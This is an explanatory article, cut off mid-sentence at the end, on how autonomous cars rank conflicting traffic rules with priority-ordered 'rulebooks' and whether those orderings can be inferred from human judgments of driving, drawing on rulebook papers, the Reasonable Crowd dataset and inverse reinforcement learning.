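# Learning which traffic rule takes priority: can an autonomous car's rule ordering be inferred from data?

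## Stating the rules and what it means for one to outrank another

An autonomous car chooses its own path and speed, so somebody has to define beforehand what counts as a good choice. Engineers write that definition as a set of rules, such as not hitting anyone, staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit, leaving room around parked cars and reaching the destination. They draw these rules from traffic law, common sense about safety, local driving habits and what passengers will tolerate. On most stretches of road a car can follow all the rules at once, but where it can't, it needs a priority ordering, which specifies which rules outrank which others. Engineers can write that ordering by hand, or they can try to infer it from data on how people drive and which drives people find reasonable. Whether it can be inferred depends first on how a priority ordering is defined.

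*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), written at the self-driving company nuTonomy, describes a simple conflict between rules. A car approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. If it stays in its lane, it hits the obstacle. If it swerves, it crosses a double solid line, but nobody is coming the other way. Almost any driver would swerve. But a car given only the rules "do not collide" and "do not cross a double solid line" has no grounds for doing so. Each option breaks one rule, so counting broken rules gives a tie. Adding up how badly each option breaks its rule would require a way to weigh impact speed against centimetres over the line, which the two rules don't provide.

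### Rules as scores

Censi and colleagues define a rule as a function that takes a trajectory, which is one way for the car to drive through a given traffic situation, together with what everyone else on the road does meanwhile. It returns a violation score, which is zero when the trajectory fully complies with the rule and increases with the severity of the violation.

Each rule scores a violation with a number rather than a yes or no, because the car may have to break the rule for the sake of something more important, and it should then break it as little as possible. If the speed limit is 45 km/h, a rule that returns 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise gives a car that must speed no reason to slow down again. A better score is the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess over the limit. For collisions with people, the paper proposes the kinetic energy transferred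 to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid an impact still brakes. The formalism has no category for forbidden or impossible outcomes, so the car has to take the least terrible option even when all of them are terrible.

These choices can change which of two drives counts as the worse violation, even when the priority order of the rules stays the same. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h, and one drive spends 20 seconds at 47 km/h while another spends 4 seconds at 70. Measured by time over the limit, the second violation is milder (4 against 20). Measured by time multiplied by excess speed, the first is milder (40 against 100).

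*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) builds its scores in stages, first for each moment, then for each road user over the whole trajectory, then across all the road users the rule concerns. Its rule on keeping clear of pedestrians demands a wider gap at higher speed and uses the worst moment with each pedestrian. Its lane rule averages squared distances over time, so one second spent a metre over the line scores the same as four seconds spent half a metre over it. If that equivalence seems odd, the fault lies in the score, and an ordering learned using that score will have the same fault.

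### Ranked, tied and left open

An ordering can relate two rules in three ways, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a driving example of each. One rule may outrank the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. The two may tie, as do staying in the drivable area and respecting the lane's direction. Or the ordering may leave them unranked (also called incomparable), as with the safety of property and the safety of animals.

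A total order ranks every pair of rules, while a partial order can leave some pairs unranked. A preorder allows both unranked pairs and ties. It requires only that every rule ranks at least as high as itself and that, if rule A ranks at least as high as rule B and B at least as high as rule C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

Ties and unranked pairs are easy to confuse, because in both cases neither rule outranks the other. A later version of the ordering may put either rule of an unranked pair first, but under the definitions that Censi and colleagues use, no later refinement may turn a tie into a ranking.

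Their rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder of priorities over them. The rulebook then ranks trajectories by the following test. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r on which x does worse,

r(x) > r(y),

there is some rule r′ that strictly outranks r and on which x does better,

r′(x) < r′(y).

Trajectory x passes the test against y if, for every rule on which x does worse than y, x does better on some higher rule. If x passes against y but y fails against x, x is strictly better. If both fail, the rulebook does not rank the two trajectories.

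If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross a double solid line", the car in the opening case should swerve, however far over the line it goes. Swerving breaks the line rule but does better on the collision rule, which ranks higher. Colliding can't be justified in the same way, because no rule ranks above the one it breaks. Under this strict priority, also called lexicographic priority after the way a dictionary sorts words, no gain on lower rules can make up for a loss on a higher one.

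Censi and colleagues prove that the test never produces a cycle in which x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, yet x does worse than z on some rule. Then either the step from z to y or the step from y to x made things worse on that rule, so the same step must have improved things on a higher rule. If the other step undid that improvement, it must have brought an improvement on a still higher rule. Because a rulebook has finitely many rules, this process must end, and it can end only at a higher rule on which x does better than z.

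### Overtaking an obstacle, worked through

In the main driving example in Censi and colleagues, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. In *a* the obstacle blocks the car. In *b* the car stays in its lane but passes closer to the obstacle than a minimum distance. In *c* it crosses the lane boundary and passes with enough room, and *d* is a longer version of the same manoeuvre. Four rules score each trajectory. Blockage, lane keeping and clearance are scored 0 or 1 to keep the example simple, and the path length score is the length of the trajectory.

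| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second shortest | third shortest | longest |

Suppose the designers agree to rank blockage highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between but not ranked against each other. Four trajectories give six pairs to check.

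Trajectory *b* does worse than *a* only on path length, and it does better on blockage, which outranks path length, so *b* passes. In the other direction, *a* does worse on blockage, which no rule outranks, so *a* fails. Hence *b* is strictly better than *a*. Trajectories *c* and *d* are also strictly better than *a* because they do worse on lane keeping and path length but better on blockage, which outranks both. The first three scores are equal for *c* and *d*, so *c* is strictly better because its path is shorter.

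The remaining comparisons are *b* with *c* and *b* with *d*. Trajectory *b* does worse than *c* on clearance. The only rule above clearance is blockage, where both score 0, so *b* cannot rank above *c*. Trajectory *c* does worse than *b* on lane keeping, and again the only higher rule is blockage, so *c* cannot rank above *b*. The rulebook therefore leaves them unranked. Although *b* is shorter, path length is the lowest rule, so a better score on it cannot offset a worse score on any other rule. The same reasoning leaves *b* and *d* unranked.

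So the partial order settles four pairs out of six, and one more decision settles the rest.

| Middle of the ordering | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping and clearance unranked | *b* before *a*; *c* before *d* before *a*; *b* unranked against *c* and *d* |
| Lane keeping above clearance | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* |
| Clearance above lane keeping | *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* |

Censi and colleagues ran both completed orderings through the planner for their test car, a Renault Zoe, with a parked vehicle as the obstacle. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed inside the lane but passed too close to the parked vehicle. With clearance first, the path left enough room but crossed the lane boundary. Neither path is obviously wrong, and a person's preference between them is some evidence of which rule they put first.

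Scores of 0 or 1 don't show how harsh strict priority can be. Wongpiromsarn gives a fuller example, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. It can carry on, slow down gently, brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed and move one metre out of its lane. Avoiding pedestrians outranks lane keeping, which outranks both traffic flow and passenger comfort. The rulebook doesn't rank those last two against each other. Suppose a pedestrian steps out whatever the car does. Braking hard and moving over both avoid the collision, but braking ranks first because it keeps the car in its lane. That one metre decides the ranking despite braking's scores of 15 on traffic flow and 12.25 on comfort, and it would still do so if those scores were a hundred times larger.

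If nobody steps out, the same rulebook ranks the same four trajectories differently. Carrying on rises from last place to first, and moving over falls from second place to last. A rulebook in its 2019 form ranks outcomes once they are known, but a car has to choose before then. Wongpiromsarn addresses this by measuring each trajectory's risk under each rule across the possible outcomes, then applying the same test to those numbers.

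### Adding to a rulebook without undoing it

The overtaking example began with a partial order and ended with a total one. Censi and colleagues intend this to be the normal process. Engineers start from a base rulebook that many countries could share, adapt it to local law, and keep adding to it until the planner has a total order. For this to be safe, an addition must not reverse anything the base rulebook has already settled. The paper proves that three operations meet this condition, so if x was strictly better than y before the change, it still is afterwards.

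The simplest is to add a priority between two unranked rules, as with lane keeping and clearance above.

Designers may also merge tied rules into a single rule. The merged score must rise whenever either of the original scores rises, as a sum with positive weights does. The weights set an exchange rate between the rules, which strict priority had avoided. In one of the paper's experiments, a car has to change lanes close to an intersection, with a parked vehicle in the way. The planner uses a merged rule that adds the penalty for a late lane change to a constant times the penalty for sharp turning. It produces one path when the constant is zero and a different one when the constant is positive. The priority ordering is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose the constant.

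The third operation adds a new rule below all the others. The new rule can only separate trajectories that score the same on every existing rule.

Anywhere else, a new rule can reverse or remove an existing ranking between trajectories. In the overtaking example, suppose a fifth rule forbids forcing oncoming traffic to brake, and *c* and *d* break it while *a* and *b* keep it. If the rule goes at the very top, *a*, the blocked trajectory that came last under every ordering so far, moves ahead of both *c* and *d*. If it goes beside blockage with no ranking between the two, *a* and *c* lose their clear order. A rule added in the middle can also change the result. If *d* has a gentler swerve than *c*, a rule for smooth steering just above path length moves *d* ahead of *c*, which had won only by being shorter.

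A collision experiment in the same paper shows how splitting the top rule can change the best trajectory. Two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. Braking is capped at 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car cannot avoid hitting one of them. With a single rule that scores any collision by its expected speed, the best trajectory swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more distance to slow down. The experiment then splits the rule in two, giving avoidance of collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoidance of collisions that a third party causes. The best trajectory now stays in lane and hits the vehicle that is driving against the traffic. The impact is faster, but the other driver is to blame. Whether that is an improvement is a moral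 question that the mathematics of preorders cannot settle.

Designers can always refine a rulebook into a total order that contradicts none of its preferences, and a best trajectory under the total order is also a best one under the original rulebook. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on this result. The second part follows from the first because any trajectory that was strictly better under the original rulebook would also be strictly better under the total order. In the overtaking example, *b* and *c* each win under one of the total orders, and no trajectory beats either of them under the partial order.

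So a planner loses nothing by working with a total order. Anyone inferring priorities from the finished car should be more careful, because the total order includes both rankings that someone intended and rankings that someone chose only because the software required a complete ordering.

### Orders over classes of tied rules

Xiao and colleagues do not allow unranked pairs. They sort the rules into classes, treat rules in the same class as tied, and require a total order over the classes. To compare two trajectories, they find the highest-ranked class in which each one breaks a rule. The trajectory whose highest broken class ranks lower is better. If both trajectories have the same highest broken class, the one with the smaller worst score in that class is better.

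Their example ranks "no collision" first, lane keeping and the speed limit tied in the middle, and comfort last. Trajectory *a* breaks the collision rule, so it ranks last. Trajectories *b* and *c* don't, so they are compared by their worst score in the middle class. Trajectory *b* ranks first because its worst score is 0.35, compared with 0.4 for *c*.

A score of 0.35 on one rule can be compared with 0.4 on another only if the two share a scale. The paper puts every score between 0 and 1, dividing by a maximum distance over the line for the lane rule and by the vehicle's top speed for the speed limit. Someone has to choose these maximums, and within a class they determine how large a violation of one rule counts as equal to a given violation of another, although this trade-off is not stated explicitly.

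Taking the worst score also departs slightly from the merging that Censi and colleagues permit. Suppose two trajectories both score 0.4 on lane keeping, while on speed the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.3. The original rulebook test prefers the first, other things being equal, but their worst scores tie. The conference paper then treats the two as equivalent. In the extended version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) instead compare them on the lower classes, where a little more comfort could make the second trajectory preferable. They reply that scores vary continuously and an exact tie is very unlikely, which seems fair for most of their rules.

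In return, they can say which trajectory is better in nearly every pair, and they use this to grade driving. A candidate trajectory fails if their optimiser can find a better one. In one scenario, the candidate had violation scores of 0.025 on lane keeping and 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles. The optimiser found an alternative that kept the clearance rule but scored 0.028 on lane keeping and 0.742 on minimum speed. The candidate failed over a hundredth of a point on a higher rule, even though the alternative drove far below the minimum speed, because strict priority requires that result. They concede that their procedure may fail too many trajectories over slight differences, and they suggest a "provisional pass" for doubtful cases.

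### How many rules there are

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Recent research systems have closer to 15. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), which presents a motion planner, lists 25 rules with a numbered priority level for each. Keeping clear of pedestrians and cyclists is at level 10. One rule at level 0 and another at level 2 measure how closely the car follows the path that a recorded expert driver took, and have no basis in law or safety.

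Ranking groups of rules instead of individual rules keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Fifteen rules make 105 pairs, and 200 rules make 19,900, far more than anyone will rank one at a time. Twelve groups make 66. But every rule in a higher group then outranks every rule in a lower one, whether or not anyone considered that particular pair.

Even the order of the groups need not hold for every vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing autonomous driving, offers its group orderings only as reference baselines, because different driving contexts call for different priorities. For example, an ambulance on duty may drive against traffic, so making progress outranks the rules on keeping to the road's layout. Censi and colleagues treat only the top priority, human safety, as settled. They consider every other priority among the groups open to discussion, would leave those that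 affect safety and liability to public regulation, and note that engineers could learn some from data.

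## Checking whether the data can reveal a priority

Before collecting any data, engineers can work out how much they could learn from a person's choice between two drives. Suppose a person compares two trajectories, x and y, through the same traffic situation and prefers x. Assume that the rules and their violation scores capture everything the person cares about, that the person judges by strict priority, and that they make no mistakes. Each of these assumptions could be wrong, but even if they all hold, engineers often learn less from a choice than they would expect.

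### What one choice implies

Under a total order, the way to compare x and y is to start at the top rule and go down until the two trajectories score differently. That rule decides the comparison, and since the person preferred x, x must do better on it. Every rule on which x does worse is further down. Therefore

some rule on which x does better outranks every rule on which x does worse.

Any total order that meets this condition would also rank x higher, so the choice cannot narrow the possible orderings further. If x does no worse on any rule, every ordering meets the condition and the choice rules out none of them. If x does no better on any rule and the person still prefers it, no ordering can explain the choice. The person either made a mistake or cares about something the rules leave out. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare pairs of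 simulated drives and concluded from the answers that their 14 rules were missing ones for comfort and for yielding at crosswalks.

If the order is partial, we can conclude only that each rule on which x does worse lies below some rule on which x does better, not necessarily the same one each time. Suppose x does better on pedestrian clearance and comfort, and worse on lane keeping and path length. Then x is preferred under a rulebook that ranks pedestrian clearance above lane keeping and comfort above path length, and ranks no other pair. Neither pedestrian clearance nor comfort outranks both of the rules on which x does worse, whereas in a total order one of them would have to.

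Even this assumes that the rulebook ranks x and y. If it leaves them unranked and someone has to choose anyway, picking x shows only that the rulebook does not rank y strictly above x.

In the overtaking example, trajectory *b* stays in its lane but passes too close to the obstacle, while *c* leaves enough room but crosses the lane boundary and is longer. Since *c* is better only on clearance, someone who chooses it ranks clearance above both lane keeping and path length. Someone who chooses *b* ranks lane keeping or path length above clearance, but the choice doesn't show which, because they may have just wanted the shorter route.

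There are six ways to order these three rules. Choosing *c* is consistent with two of them, and choosing *b* is consistent with four. If the designers already know that path length ranks last, only two orders are possible before the choice, and either choice shows which one is right.

A further comparison can replace that prior knowledge. Suppose the person who chose *b* now compares two drives that both stay in lane, and prefers the longer one because it keeps its distance from the obstacle. This person ranks clearance above path length, so path length can't be the rule that outranked clearance in the earlier choice. That rule must be lane keeping, and the full order is lane keeping, clearance, path length.

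A comparison between two drives is most informative when each drive does better on one of two rules and they score equally on all the others. Such pairs take some effort to construct. The simulated drives in Helou and colleagues broke four rules each on average, so several rules could explain a typical choice between two of them.

### Strict priority and widely spaced weights

An observer doesn't know in advance whether people judge by strict priority or by something closer to a weighted score, which multiplies each violation score by a weight and adds up the results. Under a weighted score, a large enough gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. But if the weights are far enough apart, a weighted score can reproduce any finite set of choices that strict priority produces.

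Suppose clearance outranks lane keeping, which outranks path length, and someone makes two choices.

| | Clearance | Lane keeping | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: the preferred drive is | better by 0.2 | worse by 3 | worse by 5 |
| Choice 2: the preferred drive is | equal | better by 0.5 | worse by 4 |

Weights of 200, 10 and 1 give the same answers. In choice 1 the gain is 200 × 0.2 = 40, against a loss of 10 × 3 + 5 = 35. In choice 2 the gain is 5 and the loss is 4.

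There is a general recipe. Let δ be the smallest gain on a deciding rule anywhere in the data, and let M be the largest loss on any rule below a deciding one. Make each weight K times the next one down, with K = 1 + M/δ. If m rules lie below the deciding rule, the total loss on them is at most

M(K^(m−1) + … + K + 1) = M(K^m − 1)/(K − 1) = δ(K^m − 1),

which is less than the gain of at least δK^m on the deciding rule. For the two choices above, K is 1 + 5/0.2 = 26, and the weights are 676, 26 and 1.

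In a third choice, the preferred drive is better by 0.01 on clearance and worse by 3 on lane keeping. This is consistent with strict priority but not with the weights 200, 10 and 1, which give a gain of 2 on clearance and a loss of 30 on lane keeping. Raising the clearance weight above 3,000 would make the weights fit again, but they would stop fitting if the clearance gain were only 0.001.

Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues prove the general version in *Lexicographic Descent*. They study a weighted sum in which the ratio of each weight to the one above it shrinks towards zero as a parameter k grows. For any two trajectories, the weighted sum ranks them as strict priority does once k is large enough. This is because dividing the sum by the weight of the highest rule on which the trajectories differ keeps the difference on that rule fixed, while the differences on lower rules shrink towards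 zero as k grows. In general, no single k works for every possible pair of trajectories, but a dataset contains finitely many pairs, so the largest k that any of them needs works for all of them.

They also cite a 1954 result by the economist Gerard Debreu. If two scores can take any real value, no single number per drive, whether a weighted sum or anything else, can represent strict priority between them exactly. Each value of the higher-priority score would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the drives that differ only on the lower-priority score, and these stretches could not overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so there cannot be a stretch for every value.

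With yes-or-no scores, the two models no longer differ. *ScenicRules* gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it, and adds up the weights of the broken rules. For a total order, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. The sum therefore agrees with strict priority on every possible pair of drives, so no amount of data could distinguish the two models.

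A car can look as though it follows strict priority even when the spacing between its rules' weights isn't extreme. Penlington and colleagues tested their method on a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Their ordering put arriving at the destination above keeping to the lane, so the car should change lanes and pass. It did in 14 of 15 versions of the scenario, even though the top rule of five had only about 22 times the weight of the bottom one at the end of each planning step.

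Choices that agree with strict priority support only the weaker claim that people give one rule far more weight than another for violations of the sizes in the data. An engineer who extends the ordering to much smaller or larger violations is making an untested assumption.

### Two choices that rule out strict priority

Strict priority can still fail a test that a weighted score passes, even with only two choices. Suppose a person accepts a breach of 0.1 on rule 1 to avoid a breach of 10 on rule 2. If the drives differ in no other way, rule 2 must outrank rule 1 under strict priority. But the same person then refuses a breach of 5 on rule 1 that would avoid a breach of 0.5 on rule 2, which means rule 1 must outrank rule 2.

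No strict ordering can account for both choices. Tying the rules or leaving them unranked doesn't help, because the rulebook test would then prefer neither drive in either comparison. A weighted score can account for both. The first choice requires rule 1's weight to be less than 100 times rule 2's, and the second requires it to be more than a tenth of rule 2's, so equal weights would work.

Helou and colleagues report one of the two pairs of drives this test needs. Experts had written a rulebook that ranked driving on the correct side of the road above leaving room for vehicles on the right. One drive badly broke the clearance rule, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side. All 14 annotators preferred the drive that strayed. Helou and colleagues see this as a possible limitation of strict priority, but the pair alone is just as consistent with a strict ordering that puts clearance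 first. In the missing pair, one car would drive well into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimetres of clearance. Few people seem likely to approve of that, so strict priority would probably fail, at least with the current scores.

The contradiction depends on how the rules score breaches, so redefining a rule can remove it. If rule 1 scored any breach up to 0.1 as zero, it would no longer affect the first choice and could outrank rule 2 throughout. Helou and colleagues found a likely case of this with pedestrians on the sidewalk. Their rulebook ranked a drive that changed lanes to keep away from the pedestrians above one that it counted as passing too close. None of the 14 annotators agreed with that ranking, and the researchers suspected that the required distance was too large.

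The contradiction could also come from an unmeasured difference between the drives, such as sharp steering in one of the four, or from pooling answers from people with different priorities. The same person may also rank the two rules differently beside a school than on an empty road. A careful test would therefore use one person and one traffic situation, with drives that differ only on the two rules.

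### Pairs of rules that stay unranked

An ordering learned from choices will usually leave some rules unranked against each other. The choices look the same whether two rules are tied or unranked, so these gaps shouldn't be read as a finding about people. Censi and colleagues compare trajectories by checking only whether one rule strictly outranks another. Replacing a tie with an unranked pair, while keeping all the strict priorities, therefore leaves the ranking of every pair of trajectories unchanged. The distinction affects only what designers may do with the two rules later.

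Helou and colleagues describe unranked rules as ones between which the rulebook is indifferent, such as clearance on the left and clearance on the right. Their rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs of drives, mostly because of those two rules. In one such pair, 11 of 14 annotators preferred the drive with the milder violation on the left and the worse one on the right. This is only weak evidence that people care which side a violation is on, because 14 coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. The annotators may also have been reacting to the size of the two gaps.

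Several things could lie behind an unranked pair, and further comparisons can often separate them.

| Why the pair is unranked | What more comparisons would show |
|---|---|
| People trade one violation against the other | Choices depend on how large each violation is |
| People don't mind which rule gives way | Choices split about evenly, whatever the sizes |
| People disagree about which rule comes first | Each person is consistent, but people differ |
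| The rules never conflict in the data | Nothing, until somebody builds a situation in which they do |

Missing conflicts are the hardest of these to notice. If no pair of drives sets rule A against rule B, people's choices can't show which rule ranks higher, however many people answer. The traffic situations in Helou and colleagues contain no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so the data can't show when a car may run a red light. When *ScenicRules* used the same data to check its own rules, it left out progress and passenger comfort because of the dataset's limitations.

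Rules that overlap cause a similar problem. A car that hits a pedestrian has also come too close to one, so a drive that avoids the collision usually does better on both rules. When people prefer that drive, either rule could explain the preference. Helou and colleagues report that they could not avoid correlations between violations of these two rules. Both kinds of violation were also much less common in their data than violations of lane keeping or vehicle clearance.

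Ordinary driving contains even fewer conflicts that could reveal a priority. Penlington and colleagues ran two different planners on 150 recorded traffic situations, chosen because the recorded driver had kept the top three rules. In 117 of them, the planners' scores differed by no more than a thousandth on any rule. Both planners kept all five rules in most situations, and a drive that keeps every rule fits every ordering of those rules equally well.

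Software can hide these gaps. In an example from *ScenicRules*, four rules receive weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1 because the ordering doesn't rank the bottom two against each other. The score treats breaking either of those two rules as equally bad, even though nobody made that judgment.

### How many orderings there are

Two rules can stand in three relations if ties are not allowed: either may outrank the other, or they may be unranked. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Helou and colleagues put the number of possible rulebooks at up to

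3^(n(n−1)/2).

The 14 rules form 91 pairs with three possible relations each, so the bound is 3^91, or about 2.6 × 10^43. Allowing ties would add a fourth relation per pair and raise the bound further.

The true number is smaller because priorities have to be transitive. Three rules give 3^3 = 27 combinations, but eight of them are not orderings. Two are cycles, and six rank one rule above a second and the second above a third but leave the first and third unranked. That leaves 19 partial orders, of which six are total. The count still grows very quickly. *ScenicRules* reports more than 10^35 possible orders for its 19 rules. The total orders alone number about 1.2 × 10^17.

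These figures rule out checking every ordering in turn, but learning one need not take a huge amount of data. A choice with two possible answers can at best halve the number of remaining orderings, so finding a total order takes at least 57 choices for 19 rules and at least 37 for 14. If every choice were free of error and set exactly one rule against one other, few more would be needed. Helou and colleagues had 1,682 pairs of drives. For an engineer with a dataset of that size, the limit is the number of comparisons that bring the right rules into conflict and that people answer consistently.

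### What behaviour leaves open

So far we have assumed that people always choose what they prefer. Without that assumption, we can infer much less about priorities from behaviour, as the cut-in scenario in Penlington and colleagues shows. Besides their weighted method, they ran a planner that deals with the rules one at a time, starting with the highest. It had the same ordering, with arrival above lane keeping, but it stayed behind the traffic in all 15 versions, apparently because it settled on plans that were only locally best. An observer who assumed that this car was choosing its best option would conclude that lane keeping outranks arrival, the reverse of the ordering its engineers gave it.

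Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a weighted score with its sign reversed can serve as one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. This set always contains useless members. Martin notes in a university lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a constant reward explains any behaviour, and that multiplying a reward by five does not change the behaviour it explains.

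For driving, a constant reward means every weight is zero and all drives are equally good. Comparison data rule this out, since a person who prefers one drive to another doesn't consider them equally good, but demonstrations don't, because they record what a driver did and not the alternatives the driver rejected.

A car can imitate a driver well without finding the right reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but they note that it may never recover that reward. So a car that drives like the expert on familiar roads may still have learned different priorities, and the difference could appear only in an unfamiliar conflict.

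Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough to infer their preferences if the observer doesn't know how rational they are. Other ambiguities are less serious. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the preferences it represents, and when several rewards fit because the observer has seen too few environments, watching optimal behaviour in more of them can resolve the ambiguity.

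The argument treats behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from earlier work, that whatever policy a machine then adopts, its shortfall under some remaining reward would be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

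They argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Some absurd explanations are very short, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. Another absurd explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. A driver who wants to crash but always picks the action that serves this wish worst behaves just like a careful driver, and the programs describing the two drivers are about equally long.

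The case against simplicity relies on a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Human preferences and biases could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. The argument may also wrongly rule out simplicity in physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and one can invent absurd divisions there too, such as a law that lists everything that happens, yet simplicity still seems a reasonable guide to the laws of physics. These objections don't apply to the reversed driver, because reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the length of the program, however short the sensible explanation is.

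The ambiguity hardly matters for predicting what drivers will do, since all these explanations predict the same behaviour, but it matters for a car that should respect people's priorities without repeating their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions and sufficient data will be enough.

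A common assumption is that people usually choose the better option and err at random. This seems fairly safe when someone watches two videos and says which drive was more reasonable, because slow reactions and poor steering don't affect the answer. Even then, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's statements about their own values can shift with the order of the questions. The assumption is much riskier for recorded driving, because drivers repeat the same mistakes. For example, a driver who does 50 km/h every morning on a road with a limit of 45 may rank progress above the speed limit, never look at the speedometer, or believe that the limit is 50. A log of the car's speed fits all three explanations, and recording more such mornings wouldn't help distinguish them.

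## Collecting people's judgments of which drive is more reasonable

Recorded driving leaves out the alternatives that drivers rejected, so researchers can instead show people two drives through the same traffic situation and ask which is better. Helou and colleagues did this on a large scale to build their dataset, Reasonable Crowd.

The team, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, built 92 scenarios, each consisting of a map and other road users with fixed paths. They also built 576 trajectories through these scenarios, about six for each. They made some scenarios by hand and picked others from a large number that a traffic simulator had produced, looking for situations in which driving rules conflict.

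On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 65 annotators compared 1,682 pairs of trajectories. For each pair, an annotator watched two videos and picked the one with more reasonable driving. This produced 40,560 annotations, an average of 24 per pair and 624 per person.

Annotators needed more than 3,000 approved tasks on the site, an approval rating of at least 97%, and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, which the researchers checked with a questionnaire. They also had to pass a test on easy pairs. These conditions keep out careless workers, but they also mean the answers come from a few dozen experienced North American drivers who do a lot of online piecework.

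### The rules and the experts' ordering

Experts wrote 14 rules and a violation score for each. In the table, "vulnerable road user" means a pedestrian, cyclist or other person not protected by a vehicle.

| Rule | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Avoid collisions with vulnerable road users | A collision; worse with a harder impact |
| Avoid collisions with vehicles | A collision; worse with a harder impact |
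| Stay in the drivable area | Leaving the road; worse the further the car goes |
| Keep clear of pedestrians off the road | Coming too close; the required gap grows with speed |
| Keep clear of pedestrians on the road | Coming too close; the required gap grows with speed |
| Signal the intent to keep clear of a vulnerable road user ahead | Not slowing down enough to acknowledge them |
| Yield to vehicles | Making a vehicle with right of way change its course |
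| Drive on the correct side of the road | Driving against traffic; worse with time and distance over |
| Keep clear of parked cars | Driving too close |
| Keep clear of vehicles on the right | Driving too close |
| Keep clear of vehicles on the left | Driving too close |
| Keep clear of vehicles in front | Driving too close |
| Keep to the speed limit | Speeding; worse with time and excess speed |
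| Stay in lane | Crossing a lane boundary, even legally |

The experts then arranged the rules in a rulebook without seeing the dataset. They put collisions above everything else and ranked 87 of the 91 pairs of rules. The four pairs they didn't rank were clearance from pedestrians on the road and clearance from pedestrians off it; clearance on the left and clearance on the right; front clearance and the speed limit; and front clearance and lane keeping.

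The study compared two drives by the highest-ranked rule each broke, much as Xiao and colleagues do. If that rule was the same for both, the study compared how badly each drive broke it.

### Turning votes into labels

Annotators often disagreed, but the researchers needed a single answer for each pair, which they could then compare with a model's answer. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It gives each drive a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that a person prefers drive x to drive y with probability

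s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)).

Suppose 15 people compare each pair among three drives, A, B and C. They prefer A to B by 10 votes to 5, A to C by 12 to 3, and B to C by 10 to 5. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly. For example, A should win against C with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and it won 12 of the 15 votes. The drive with the higher strength in each pair gets the label "more reasonable".

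Real votes rarely fit so neatly. Suppose B instead beats A by 8 votes to 7, while the other results stay the same. No strengths fit all three pairs now, so the model takes those that make the observed votes most probable. At these strengths, each drive's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A has 19 wins, B has 18 and C has 8, which gives strengths of about 2.89, 2.62 and 1. For A, the expected number of wins is

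15 × (2.89/5.51 + 2.89/3.89) ≈ 19.

A therefore counts as more reasonable than B, although 8 of the 15 people who compared them directly chose B.

This is sensible if the votes are noisy, because the results against C are further evidence about A and B. It works less well if people object to A only when they see it next to B. Giving each drive a single score also removes any cycles. If the crowd preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the labels would still put the three drives in order, so the labels can't show whether the crowd's preferences form an ordering.

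The researchers measured how far people agreed on a pair by

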